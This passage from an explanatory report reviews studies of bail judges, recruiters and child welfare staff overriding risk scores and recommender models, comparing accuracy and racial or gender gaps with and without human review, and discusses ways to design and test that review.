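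The researchers extrapolated from trends across strict and lenient judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, as in the New York bail study described earlier.

At the judges' own release rates, their overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 69% did worse than releasing the same number of people at random.

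The overall figures suggest how an experienced judge could do worse than chance. Among released defendants, 15.9% committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct. The margin of error is wide enough that the true rate for jailed defendants could be as high as the rate for released ones. The estimate that 69% of judges did worse than chance is similarly uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 41% to 97%. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much more certain.

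Angelova and colleagues also checked whether the judges were pursuing some other goal. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. At least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group of defendants examined, including groups defined by race, age and education.

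The other 10% of judges, about six of the 62, did better than the algorithm. Luck does not explain the differences between judges. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and found that if one judge's predicted result was one point worse than another's in the earlier half, that judge was about 0.7 points worse in the later half.

The researchers also measured fairness by comparing release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About a third of the judges in this court produced a smaller gap than the algorithm would have. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm generally also produced smaller racial gaps, though they did not eliminate them.

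### What set the better judges apart

Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm with all the others. Misconduct rates averaged 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's in the first group and 1.5 points below it in the second. Estimates for individual judges are imprecise, so some judges in the second group may not have beaten the algorithm.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, so an employer or court could not find its best reviewers by counting overrides. The better judges did not differ detectably from the others in experience, sex, race, political party or legal training. Only a background in police work predicted performance, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

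The groups also used the algorithm's inputs in almost the same way. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those inputs alone. The predicted decisions would have given the two groups nearly identical misconduct rates. The better judges' actual decisions had better results than the predicted ones, while the other judges' had worse results, which suggests that the groups differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked.

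For example, the weaker judges were less likely than the better judges to release people who had no phone number or lived out of state, although these facts were weak predictors of risk. They were more likely to release people whom the court officer had flagged for aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

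The weaker judges also reacted more to alarming but irrelevant cases. After a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, that judge's release rate for other defendants fell by an average of 5.4 points over the next four shifts. The drop was 5.6 points among the weaker judges, while the better judges showed no detectable change. For non-white defendants the drop was about 10 points. Angelova and colleagues see this as a mistake about risk. Albright suggests that judges may instead fear public criticism more after such a case. If so, better information about risk would not be enough to change their behaviour.

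The better judges relied less on money bail and more on conditions such as supervision and addiction treatment, which complicates the comparison with the algorithm. If treatment prevents new arrests, some of these judges' advantage came from helping the people they released rather than from choosing the right people to release. Their results would still be better, but a court could then get some of the same benefit by offering treatment more widely, without giving judges more freedom to override the algorithm.

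### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

None of these comparisons shows how the same judges would have decided without any advice. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this by giving judges a risk assessment in a randomly chosen subset of cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and nine facts about criminal history. Its scores lead to a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. When judges did not see the recommendation, their decisions differed from it in slightly more than 30% of cases. When they saw it, they agreed with it about 5.6 percentage points more often. In cases of disagreement, the tool's recommendation was usually harsher than the judge's decision.

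The researchers considered two kinds of error: requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, and giving a signature bond to someone who went on to commit misconduct. They could not observe the first kind directly, but random assignment let them calculate whether the advice changed how often it happened. Suppose that 55 of every 100 defendants receive a signature bond and stay out of trouble when judges have no advice, and 57 do when judges have it. Because cases were assigned at random, both groups should contain the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If judges with advice correctly released two more of them, they must have required cash bail needlessly from two fewer.

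The advice left the overall error rate unchanged. Judges followed it slightly more often but did not become more accurate.

The tool never decided a case alone in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results it could have produced. They concluded that the tool alone would have done worse than the judges, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who did not need it. Replacing the judges with a large language model would also have produced worse decisions.

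Results by race come from earlier analyses of the trial. In a 2024 draft of the paper, the researchers reported that the tool recommended unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white ones. A 2023 analysis led by Kosuke Imai, who also worked on the paper, found that giving judges the tool's advice had little effect on racial differences in their decisions. Together, these results suggest that judges did not simply adopt the tool's disparity. They do not show that judges noticed it, because judges who gave the tool little weight would also have been little affected by its bias.

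### Why the two studies disagree about the algorithm alone

Angelova and colleagues found that an algorithm would have done better than most judges, while Ben-Michael and colleagues found that one would have done worse. The main reason may be that the two studies used the algorithms differently. Angelova and colleagues let each judge set the number of people to release and used the algorithm only to select them. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's actual recommendations, including its cut-off. A tool can rank defendants better than a judge and still produce worse decisions if its cut-off is too strict.

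The result also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Ben-Michael and colleagues score a way of making decisions as follows:

total cost = wrongful releases + w × needless cash bail

Here w is how bad one needless demand for cash bail is relative to one wrongful release. Suppose that in 100 cases, judges make 10 wrongful releases and 15 needless demands for bail, while a stricter tool makes 7 and 25. If both errors are equally bad, w is 1, and the weighted total of errors is 25 for the judges and 32 for the tool. If needless bail is only a fifth as bad, the totals are 13 and 12, so the tool does better. The totals are equal when w is 0.3. No one can determine from data what w should be, because that depends on how someone weighs an innocent person's time in jail against the harm of a crime.

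The places and tools differed too. The mid-Atlantic city had built its score from its own defendants' records and updated it several times, while the Public Safety Assessment is a general tool that many counties use. Judges in the city usually decided before hearing from the defendant, so they had little chance to learn anything beyond the report.

The study of 62 judges could tell good judges from bad ones, while the trial gives an average for the court. Both results could be correct if the people making Dane County's decisions were like the city's best judges. Neither study is therefore good evidence about judges in general. The Wisconsin results are also provisional, since Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

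### Accuracy, racial gaps and bias in the score

Overrides raise three separate questions, which people often treat as one: whether they are accurate, whether they widen racial gaps, and whether they correct a bias in the score. For example, a judge who ignored the score and released people by tossing a coin would treat every race alike but would be inaccurate. If she instead never overrode the score, she would add nothing to its racial gap, but she would not correct any bias in it either.

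Angelova and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on accuracy. They found that most judges' overrides made decisions worse and a few judges' made them better. The Wisconsin trial mainly tests whether advice helps judges, which is a different question. Even if a court finds that a tool doesn't help its judges, it could still be right not to let the tool decide.

The best evidence on racial gaps is from Kentucky, where overrides widened the statewide gap between Black and white defendants with the same score. Albright reports that Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac also found that judges may be more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score.

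These comparisons cannot show whether judges corrected a biased score, because they do not test the score itself for bias. Suppose that heavier policing had given Black defendants more convictions, and therefore more points, than white defendants who behaved the same way. A Black defendant with eight points would be a lower risk than a white defendant with eight points. A judge correcting this bias would be more lenient towards the Black defendant, so the judges in Kentucky would have made the bias worse. If the score instead understated Black defendants' risk, some of the same overrides could have made decisions more accurate.

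To find out whether judges correct the score, researchers have to compare people with the same potential for misconduct. Angelova and colleagues measured fairness this way and found that about a third of judges reduced the algorithm's racial gap.

Private information can help a judge correct a biased score. Shameka Parrish-Wright managed the Kentucky branch of the Bail Project, an organisation that helps people get out of jail before trial. She told The Intercept that the state's tool counted the lack of a permanent address against defendants. Her homeless clients did return to court, with the organisation's help. A judge who knew this could reasonably override the score. But the weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city gave too much weight to a missing phone number, and a judge like them might treat homelessness as a further reason to keep these defendants in jail.

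## Recruiters and child welfare workers who may override a model

A judge who overrides a risk score decides only about the defendant in front of her, but some recruiters can also look for people the model left out. Child welfare workers hear allegations that their model does not use. Field studies of both jobs have found smaller gaps between groups in the final decisions than in the models' recommendations. This does not prove that reviewers corrected a bias, because a gap can also shrink when reviewers disagree with a model for unrelated reasons.

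### Recruiters at Jobindex

Recruiters at Jobindex, the Danish job portal, search more than 180,000 CVs for people who might suit a client's vacancy, and usually contact 15 to 25. Since 2023, a model has given recruiters a list of 100 candidates for each job before they search. A recruiter can choose people from the list and then search for more, or skip the list and only search.

Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters completed between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters used the list for 37,070 jobs and skipped it for the other 21,695. For each month, Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men. To represent the model alone, they took as many candidates from the top of each list as the recruiter had contacted for that job.

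| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters choosing from the model's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list and searched | 0.81 |
| Recruiters searching after they had used the list | 0.88 |
| List and later search combined | 0.85 |

Recruiters who used the list chose women at a rate closer to the men's than the model did, and their own searches narrowed the gap further. The combined ratio of 0.85 is an average of 0.79 for the list and 0.88 for searches, weighted by the number of men contacted from each, so roughly three quarters of those men must have come from searches. If these recruiters had been limited to the list and had approved the same people from it, the ratio would have stayed at 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold.

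Kaya and Bogers also conclude that looking at the list first made recruiters' searches fairer. The evidence for this is weaker, because recruiters chose which jobs to use the list for, partly by industry and by how difficult the job seemed. They seem to have used it more for jobs in which women fared better anyway. Recruiters had no influence on the model's lists, but its top candidates had a ratio of 0.71 in the jobs where recruiters used the list and 0.70 across all jobs, which implies about 0.68 where they skipped it. For the full lists of 100, the ratio was 0.66 where they used the list and about 0.61 where they skipped it. These differences of 0.03 and 0.05 are about as large as the 0.04 difference between the combined process and searching alone. Jobindex could test whether the list makes searches fairer by withholding it from randomly chosen jobs.

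The rise from 0.71 to 0.79 occurred within the same jobs, so the choice of jobs cannot explain why recruiters improved on the list. Recruiters probably did not set out to help women, because Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos, dates of birth and sex, although recruiters may still infer some of these details from a career history. They may have judged some qualifications better than the model did. The model learned from candidates' responses to earlier approaches, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that it learned patterns from a time when recruiters could still see names and photos.

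The measure is meant for comparing qualified candidates, but the main results compare everyone with a CV online. If clients mostly advertised for electricians, a fair recruiter would contact a larger share of the men, because more of them would be qualified. A breakdown by type of job makes this less likely to explain the whole gap, because women had the higher contact rate in only 13 of 87 categories. In childcare, women supplied 64% of the CVs, but their contact rate was 0.73 times the men's. The breakdown does not compare the model with recruiters within each category, so it cannot show whether recruiters narrowed the model's gap among people seeking similar work.

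Inferring many candidates' sex from their first names probably did not distort the results, since the pattern was similar among those who had stated their sex. Kaya works for Jobindex and was the only author with access to the data. Jobindex does not learn whom its clients hire, so the effect on hiring is unknown.

Differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in these ratios, whereas the bail judges discussed earlier differed greatly. Kaya and Bogers think the shared search tool may have made recruiters' results more alike. If so, changing that tool would affect the ratios more than retraining a few recruiters.

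### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in child welfare since August 2016. When someone reports possible neglect, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to investigate the family. The tool gives them a score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the people in the household. The highest scores lead to an investigation by default, and a supervisor must approve any exception. Allegheny County (2024) describes the tool as a complement to staff who make more than 80 intake decisions a day, and states that investigators never see the score.

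For more than a year, a programming fault made the tool misread some records, often as zero, and display incorrect scores. This gave researchers an unusual chance to study overrides. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and examined what staff had done with 11,802 reports.

Staff overrode many of the tool's errors. They investigated 66% of the cases that the tool had marked for mandatory investigation, but 57% of those it had marked by mistake. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. The investigations supported these decisions. Investigators, who had not seen the scores, opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

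Staff were less consistent when a score was too high. They clearly resisted such scores only at the top of the range, and even there they investigated most of the families the tool flagged by mistake.

The fault was also easier to catch than a racial bias would be. The county's records still held a family's correct history, so a screener could see that the score did not fit. If a model scored all Black families too high because police and schools had reported them more often, the same records would seem to confirm the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly change racial gaps.

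### The racial gap with and without the workers

The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, had raised the concern that the tool would widen such gaps. Its *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families* reports that the tool could produce unequal investigation rates for Black and non-Black families.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. They imagined a rule that investigated every family scoring 15 or more, and compared it with what workers had done. The county then supplied corrected data, and the team repeated the analysis in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. These are the corrected figures, for reports on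 which staff had a choice:

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Workers who used the tool produced less than half the gap that the tool would have produced alone. However, the choice of cut-off favours the workers in this comparison. In the original data, the tool's gap at a cut-off of 15 was the second largest for any cut-off between 10 and 20, though the workers' gap was smaller than the tool's at every one. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 partly because it led to about as many investigations as workers had ordered. In the corrected data, however, it would have led to investigations of about 59% of Black and white children combined, while workers investigated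 about 47%.

In the original figures, workers investigated about 69% of the Black children and 65% of the white children whom the tool would have selected for investigation. Among the rest, they investigated about 45% of the Black children and 40% of the white children. So for the same recommendation, workers investigated Black children slightly more often. They still narrowed the gap because they disagreed with the tool so frequently, in both directions and for both races. Any reviewer who disagrees with a model in this way will reduce its gap, as the formula in the section on measures shows. The gap fell from 20 points to 9, but it would have fallen to about 5 if workers had investigated Black children at the same rates as white children with the same recommendation.

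The Black children in each category may have had higher scores or faced more serious allegations, which could legitimately explain the extra four points. Still, the result is weak evidence that workers recognised a racial bias and corrected it.

Interviews suggest at least some of the disagreement was informed. Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 call screeners and supervisors in 2021. One screener wanted to close a report with the maximum score of 20 because the child was already in custody, so a visit would achieve nothing. Many thought the tool overrated families with long records of using public services. Five screeners said they took account of racial bias in who gets reported. But the interviews took place three years after the decisions in the data, and the researchers had shown the staff the racial figures before asking about them.

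It is also unclear whether the smaller gap came with lower accuracy. In the first analysis, the tool's hypothetical decisions were 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers'. In the corrected analysis, they were 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is better.

### Evidence that the tool narrowed the gap

Another study of the same county attributes more of the reduction in racial disparity to the tool. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, before and after the tool was introduced. Before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The study estimates that the tool cut this gap by 3.3 points.

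Most of the change came from cases with the highest scores, where an investigation is the default and the gap fell by 6 points, from about 9. Screeners also became more alike, and fewer showed very large racial gaps. On this account, the county reduced inequality by making overrides harder, whereas Cheng and colleagues credit workers' freedom to disagree with the model.

Rittenhouse and colleagues call the earlier comparison "purely theoretical", because the county never intended the tool to decide alone. The two studies answer different questions, and both answers could be right. The gap in workers' decisions may have been smaller with the tool than before it, and also smaller than it would have been if the tool had decided alone.

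The two analyses still differ on how much the tool changed the gap. In the corrected data from Stapleton and colleagues, the gap fell by only 0.7 points. That analysis starts in 2015 and counts children, while the later one starts in 2010 and counts reports. The dates matter because the overall gap dropped sharply when the tool was introduced and then partly rebounded, although the reduction lasted among the highest-risk reports.

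The gap at high scores seems to have closed partly because the county investigated more white families. Whether this was an improvement depends on how investigations affect children. Rittenhouse and colleagues looked at cases in which the county declined to investigate a report and the child entered foster care within six months. These cases became 22% rarer for white children and 11% rarer for Black children, which suggests that the county missed fewer serious cases in both groups.

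This is a before-and-after study, so another change in 2016 could have contributed, but the tool is a likely cause because the effect is concentrated at the default. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract and still work with the county. Cheng and colleagues report that an evaluation the county commissioned from Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince in 2019 also found a smaller gap in investigation rates, but possibly a larger gap in accuracy.

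### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used random assignment to avoid the problem of other changes. In a trial covering 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022, a Colorado county gave staff access to a similar tool for some families but not others. Teams of about five people heard the allegation read out, looked at the score if they had one, and agreed on whether to investigate. They were free to ignore the score.

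Access to the score seems to have helped children. Children whose teams could see the score did better by 0.05 standard deviations on an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect, which is small but statistically significant. Their hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower, though that estimate is less certain. The county did not investigate more families overall.

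Among children with below-average scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than a non-Black child. With the tool, the rates were similar. This result is imprecise because only about 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in the comparison included as few as 23 of them. Seeing the score may have corrected a prejudice about low-risk Black families, but a larger trial would have to confirm it.

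Teams investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate, with or without the tool, so they did not get these results by following the score. Grimon and Mills analysed the meeting notes and suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on recent changes. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better than a rule based on the score would have, and that such a rule would have increased investigations of Hispanic and low-income families. The tool made no decisions in the trial, so these estimates depend on assumptions. The trial belongs to a research programme led by the two researchers who built the Allegheny tool.

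### Why these reviewers may differ from those who copied bias

In the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people mostly followed even extremely biased advice. Several differences could explain why recruiters and child welfare workers departed from their models more often, but none of these studies randomised any of those differences. The Colorado trial randomised only whether a team could see a score.

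The most plausible explanation for the difference is that Allegheny's staff had more information. They had the call itself and the family's full records, whereas Wilson and colleagues' participants had nothing in the files to contradict the advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access helped staff resist wrong scores, but they could not test it because all the staff had the same access. Information alone is not enough. The doctors in Obermeyer and colleagues' study had patients' records but barely changed the racial mix of the patients the model selected. In Hoffman and colleagues' study, managers who more often overruled a hiring test got worse results.

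There is less evidence that having more time helps people correct a model's bias. Kaya and Bogers found that women's ratio rose at each stage as recruiters worked through the model's list, from 0.65 among the candidates they saw to 0.74 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.79 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers attribute the rise to closer attention but did not measure how long recruiters spent on each candidate. In Colorado, teams with the score did not discuss cases for significantly longer than teams without it, so extra discussion time probably does not explain the benefits there.

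The evidence for the freedom to add candidates is somewhat better, because the Jobindex figures compare choosing and searching within the same jobs. A search can reach women whom the model left out, but searching is not always fairer. Kaya and Bogers cite work by Hangartner, Kopp and Siegenthaler on online recruitment, in which people from immigrant and minority backgrounds received 4% to 19% fewer messages from recruiters. Hiding names and photos may have protected women at Jobindex, but the company hid them for every job in the study, so there are no jobs with visible names and photos to compare against.

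Working in groups may also help. The Colorado tool reduced disparities more in larger teams, and Allegheny's screeners often asked colleagues about difficult reports. However, neither county assigned people to groups at random, and larger teams may have differed in other ways.

The last possibility is experience of deciding without a model. Allegheny's first users had learned to read the records before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than did the decisions of senior staff who had worked without scores. It found no sign that the effect of workers' experience differed between Black and white children. If this kind of experience is what lets reviewers catch a wrong score, an agency will gradually lose it as staff who have only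 worked with the tool replace those who once worked without it.

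## Whether the approval step can be designed to correct bias

If reviewers correct a model only under certain conditions, a deployer could try to create those conditions. Gaube and colleagues list five in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, their 2026 framework for oversight. To notice a problem, reviewers need access to the relevant information, a realistic chance of detecting the problem, and the knowledge to interpret it. To act, they need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and the intervention must be practical at the pace of the work.

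Gaube and colleagues applied the framework to four example settings but did not test whether meeting the conditions makes decisions fairer. Other researchers have tested individual changes to the approval step, but some measured only accuracy. Others measured bias but used a fair model, so they could test whether reviewers add bias but not whether reviewers remove it.

### Judging the case before seeing the advice

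A reviewer who sees the model's score first may anchor on it. To prevent this, a deployer can have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the score. Green and Chen tested this in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) with 1,156 online participants, who estimated the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested again. People who saw the score immediately closed 46% of the accuracy gap between unaided people and the model. People who made an estimate first and then revised it closed 60%.

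Judging first also reduced racial differences. Participants who saw the score immediately tended to set their risk ratings 2.3 percentage points higher, relative to the score, for Black defendants than for white defendants. Among those who judged first, the difference was 0.6 points. However, the model was well calibrated, so staying close to its score was a good result. If the model had overstated Black defendants' risk, participants who stayed equally close to its score would have kept nearly all of its bias.

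The other evidence on timing concerns only accuracy. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people in Spain to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements, and gave them an AI assessment that contradicted the evidence in the last of three cases. The wrong assessment reduced accuracy more when people saw it before making their own judgement.

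### Explaining the recommendation

An explanation might expose a biased recommendation by showing what the model relied on. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher. Everyone received the same recommendations, six of which made stereotypical errors, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw either job-related words highlighted, such as "research", or words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "dance".

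Without an explanation, participants mistook 41% of the female professors for teachers but only 22% of the male professors. Explanations that highlighted gendered words halved this gap to about 10 points, while those that highlighted job-related words widened it. Accuracy was between 57% and 59% in all three groups, about the same as the model's.

The gendered words made people more willing to call a woman a professor, whether or not she was one. They also seem to have led people to mistake more male professors for teachers, which narrowed the gap without helping any women. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people who saw gendered words overrode recommendations 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words, and that the extra overrides were no more accurate.

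The two kinds of explanation came from different models that gave identical recommendations for these biographies. People therefore could not tell from the highlighted words which model had fairer results, but the words changed how much they trusted each model. A vendor could reduce overrides simply by choosing a model whose explanations look harmless. Explanations also have a weak record on accuracy. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that many studies found they made people worse at judging when to rely on advice.

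### Warnings and group statistics

Warnings address a different problem, which is that reviewers may not suspect bias. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who received a warning still followed the discriminatory model as often as others followed the fair one. This is the most direct evidence on warnings, but all users of the discriminatory model received the warning, so its separate effect is unknown.

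Daish and colleagues showed participants a chart of the model's supposed ethnic bias beside each recommendation. Participants' accuracy differed between Black and white parole candidates by an average of 27 percentage points when participants worked alone, 17 with recommendations, and 11 with recommendations and the chart. But participants made only 8 decisions alone, compared with 16 and 32 in the other two conditions. Unbiased people who are right 60% of the time would show average differences of about 27, 19 and 14 points by chance. Daish and colleagues report a simulation in which the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect, but chance could explain most of the improvement.

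Even with accurate group statistics, a reviewer may struggle to correct individual scores. Suppose an employer tells its recruiters that the model scores women about 10 points too low. US employment law forbids adjusting test scores by sex, so a recruiter could not add 10 points to every woman's score. She could read women's files more carefully, but this would not tell her which women the model had underrated. The employer should instead look for the cause of the error in the model, such as a poorly chosen input or label, and correct it there.

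### Feedback on past decisions

Feedback could teach reviewers when to trust the model, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it does. Green and Chen told some participants after each estimate whether the defendant had missed court or been arrested again. These participants were barely more accurate than people who had no advice, and the racial difference in how they departed from the score grew from 2.3 to 4.1 points. Because every outcome was a yes or a no, many began to give extreme estimates such as 0%.

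In *Human Oversight Done Right*, Walter (2023) describes an experiment he ran with two colleagues. Feedback helped people identify a biased algorithm and make better decisions. An explanation also helped them identify the bias but did not improve their decisions. Walter considers feedback most promising when the algorithm, the task and the reviewer stay the same. A language model that its supplier updates every few months would not meet this condition.

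Selective labels also limit feedback. If a recruiter underrates women, she will rarely learn this from feedback, because it covers only the people she hired.

### More time, more reviewers or better ones

Extra time helps only if the file contains evidence against the recommendation. In an earlier example, a model took 10 points off every woman's score, and a reviewer's own assessment typically differed from a fair score by 15 points. Suppose the reviewer raises a score only when her assessment is at least 20 points higher. She would then raise about 25% of the women's scores and about 9% of scores that were already fair. If more time halved the noise in her assessments, she could lower her threshold to 10 points. She would then raise half of the women's scores and still only 9% of the fair ones, but the other half of the women's scores would remain too low.

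A second reviewer offers a similar benefit with greater drawbacks. If two reviewers each independently raised 25% of the women's scores, together they would raise 44%. They would also raise about 17% of the scores that were already fair. Their judgements would not be independent, however, if both had seen the same score or the second knew that the first had approved it. Each might also leave the checking to the other, a risk Gaube and colleagues identified when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two overseers.

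A deployer could also choose reviewers for their skill, since a few bail judges consistently did better than the algorithm. It would have to measure that skill directly, because more confident participants in Green and Chen's experiments were not reliably more accurate. Professional expertise is not enough either. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that experts were better than novices at telling cases apart, but that recommendations shifted the amount of evidence they required just as much. That study did not examine bias between groups, and a reviewer selected for accuracy could still treat groups unequally.

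### Approval as a way to win acceptance

An organisation may add human approval because staff are more willing to use a model they can overrule. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested how this affects accuracy. They asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict how well US high school students had done in a maths test. Participants could get an estimate from an algorithm or another person, and knew that both were equally accurate on average. The two estimates for each student were nearly identical.

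Among participants who could not adjust the algorithm's estimate, 66% of choices were for the algorithm. Letting participants adjust the estimate raised that share by 7 percentage points. It also made them more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made those predictions less accurate. People were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did, they adjusted them by less.

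An agency that offers approval mainly to win acceptance could therefore end up with staff who use the algorithm more, trust the results more and make worse decisions. The experiment does not show whether those decisions would also be more biased. It measured acceptance only among the people making the predictions, so it also cannot show whether someone denied a benefit would accept the decision more readily if an official had approved it.

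*Putting a Human in the Loop*, the researchers' own summary on Oxford Law Blogs, suggests that the trade-off may differ for expert reviewers or for those who can use the information behind a recommendation. An agency could also cap the size of adjustments, since Sele and Chugunova cite earlier work in which permission to make small corrections was enough to increase use of an algorithm. But a cap would prevent reviewers from fixing large errors, which is where an agency needs them most.

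### Testing reviewers at work

The results of these experiments may not carry over to a particular employer or court, so each deployer needs to test its own reviewers. The simplest measure, the override rate, can mislead. Suppose three reviewers each receive 1,000 recommendations to accept or reject someone, and 100 of these are wrong:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
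| Override rate | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Sound recommendations overridden | 20 of 900 | 90 of 900 | 0 of 900 |
| Wrong final decisions | 40 | 180 | 80 |

A and B have the same override rate, but A removes most of the model's errors and B nearly doubles their number. C rarely overrides the model, yet ends up with fewer errors than B. These totals could also hide a disparity. If half of the wrong recommendations concerned women, and A corrected 48 of the 50 about men but only 32 of the 50 about women, she would have missed errors affecting 18 women and two men.

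A low override rate does not by itself show that reviewers defer too much to a tool. In Catalonia, officials use RisCanvi to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues report that officials disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates high risk go on to reoffend, and they treat this as a sign of excessive compliance. But the 3.2% covers all of the tool's ratings, and a group with an 18% reoffending rate could still be much riskier than other prisoners. To know whether officials should have disagreed more often, someone would have to identify which ratings were wrong.

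A deployer can test whether reviewers correct bias by planting cases with known errors. It could copy files that it has already assessed carefully, lower the women's scores by 10 points in half of the copies, and assign the altered and unaltered copies to reviewers at random. If reviewers correct the bias, they should raise the altered scores more often than the unaltered ones. Altering men's scores in the same way would show whether reviewers correct errors equally well for both sexes.

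A deployer running these tests would need about 80 planted errors for each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting that reviewers catch 80% of errors about men but only 60% of errors about women. It may have to pool its reviewers' results to reach that number. It should also tell reviewers that tests take place and make sure that no planted decision takes effect. A court cannot invent a defendant for a real hearing, so it can ask judges to decide copies of old cases instead.

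For real cases, the deployer needs separate records of the recommendation and the final decision, but these are not enough. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that agreement between the two does not by itself show that the reviewer relied on the recommendation. In a random sample of cases, the deployer could ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the recommendation, then count how often it changed a decision for better or worse in each group. Walter proposes that regulators require tests of human oversight for high-risk systems, and that nobody rely on human oversight where the tests show that it fails to prevent harm.

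### Supervising results instead of cases

A deployer could instead move some reviewers from approving individual cases to monitoring each group's selection and error rates, and give them the power to stop the model.

Gaube and colleagues illustrate the framework with a model that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores the applicants. Poor transcription can lower the scores of people whose first language is not English. A hiring manager can disregard the score of an applicant whose recording is unclear. A technician monitors scores and fairness measures across groups, and compliance officers decide whether a reported problem is a fairness issue. Both can stop the model. The example does not test whether such supervisors reduce bias.

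One objection to relying on monitoring is that it can take months to detect even a 10-point gap, whereas a hiring manager can correct an obvious mistake the same day. Matched-case tests before each update could catch some problems sooner, but not disparities like the one from career breaks described earlier.

If the model were stopped, recruiters would have to read every application themselves, which could take weeks for a popular job, and they might be more biased than the model. A supervisor who expects her manager to complain about the backlog may hesitate to stop it. She could limit the disruption by suspending the model for one type of job or returning to an earlier version. The deployer could also have the model pause automatically once a disparity passes a set limit, unless the supervisor gives written reasons to continue. Defaults affected decisions in Kentucky and Allegheny County,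 so an automatic pause might make her more likely to leave the model off, although neither place tested this.

The most serious objection is that individual cases would get less attention. Someone who believes that people are owed a human decision will not accept a monthly report instead, and laws such as Colorado's give people a right to have their own case reviewed. Supervisors of aggregate results would also miss errors that affect only one person. In the earlier benefits example, the late payroll file would barely change the agency's figures, and a caseworker would have to read the claimant's file to find the mistake.
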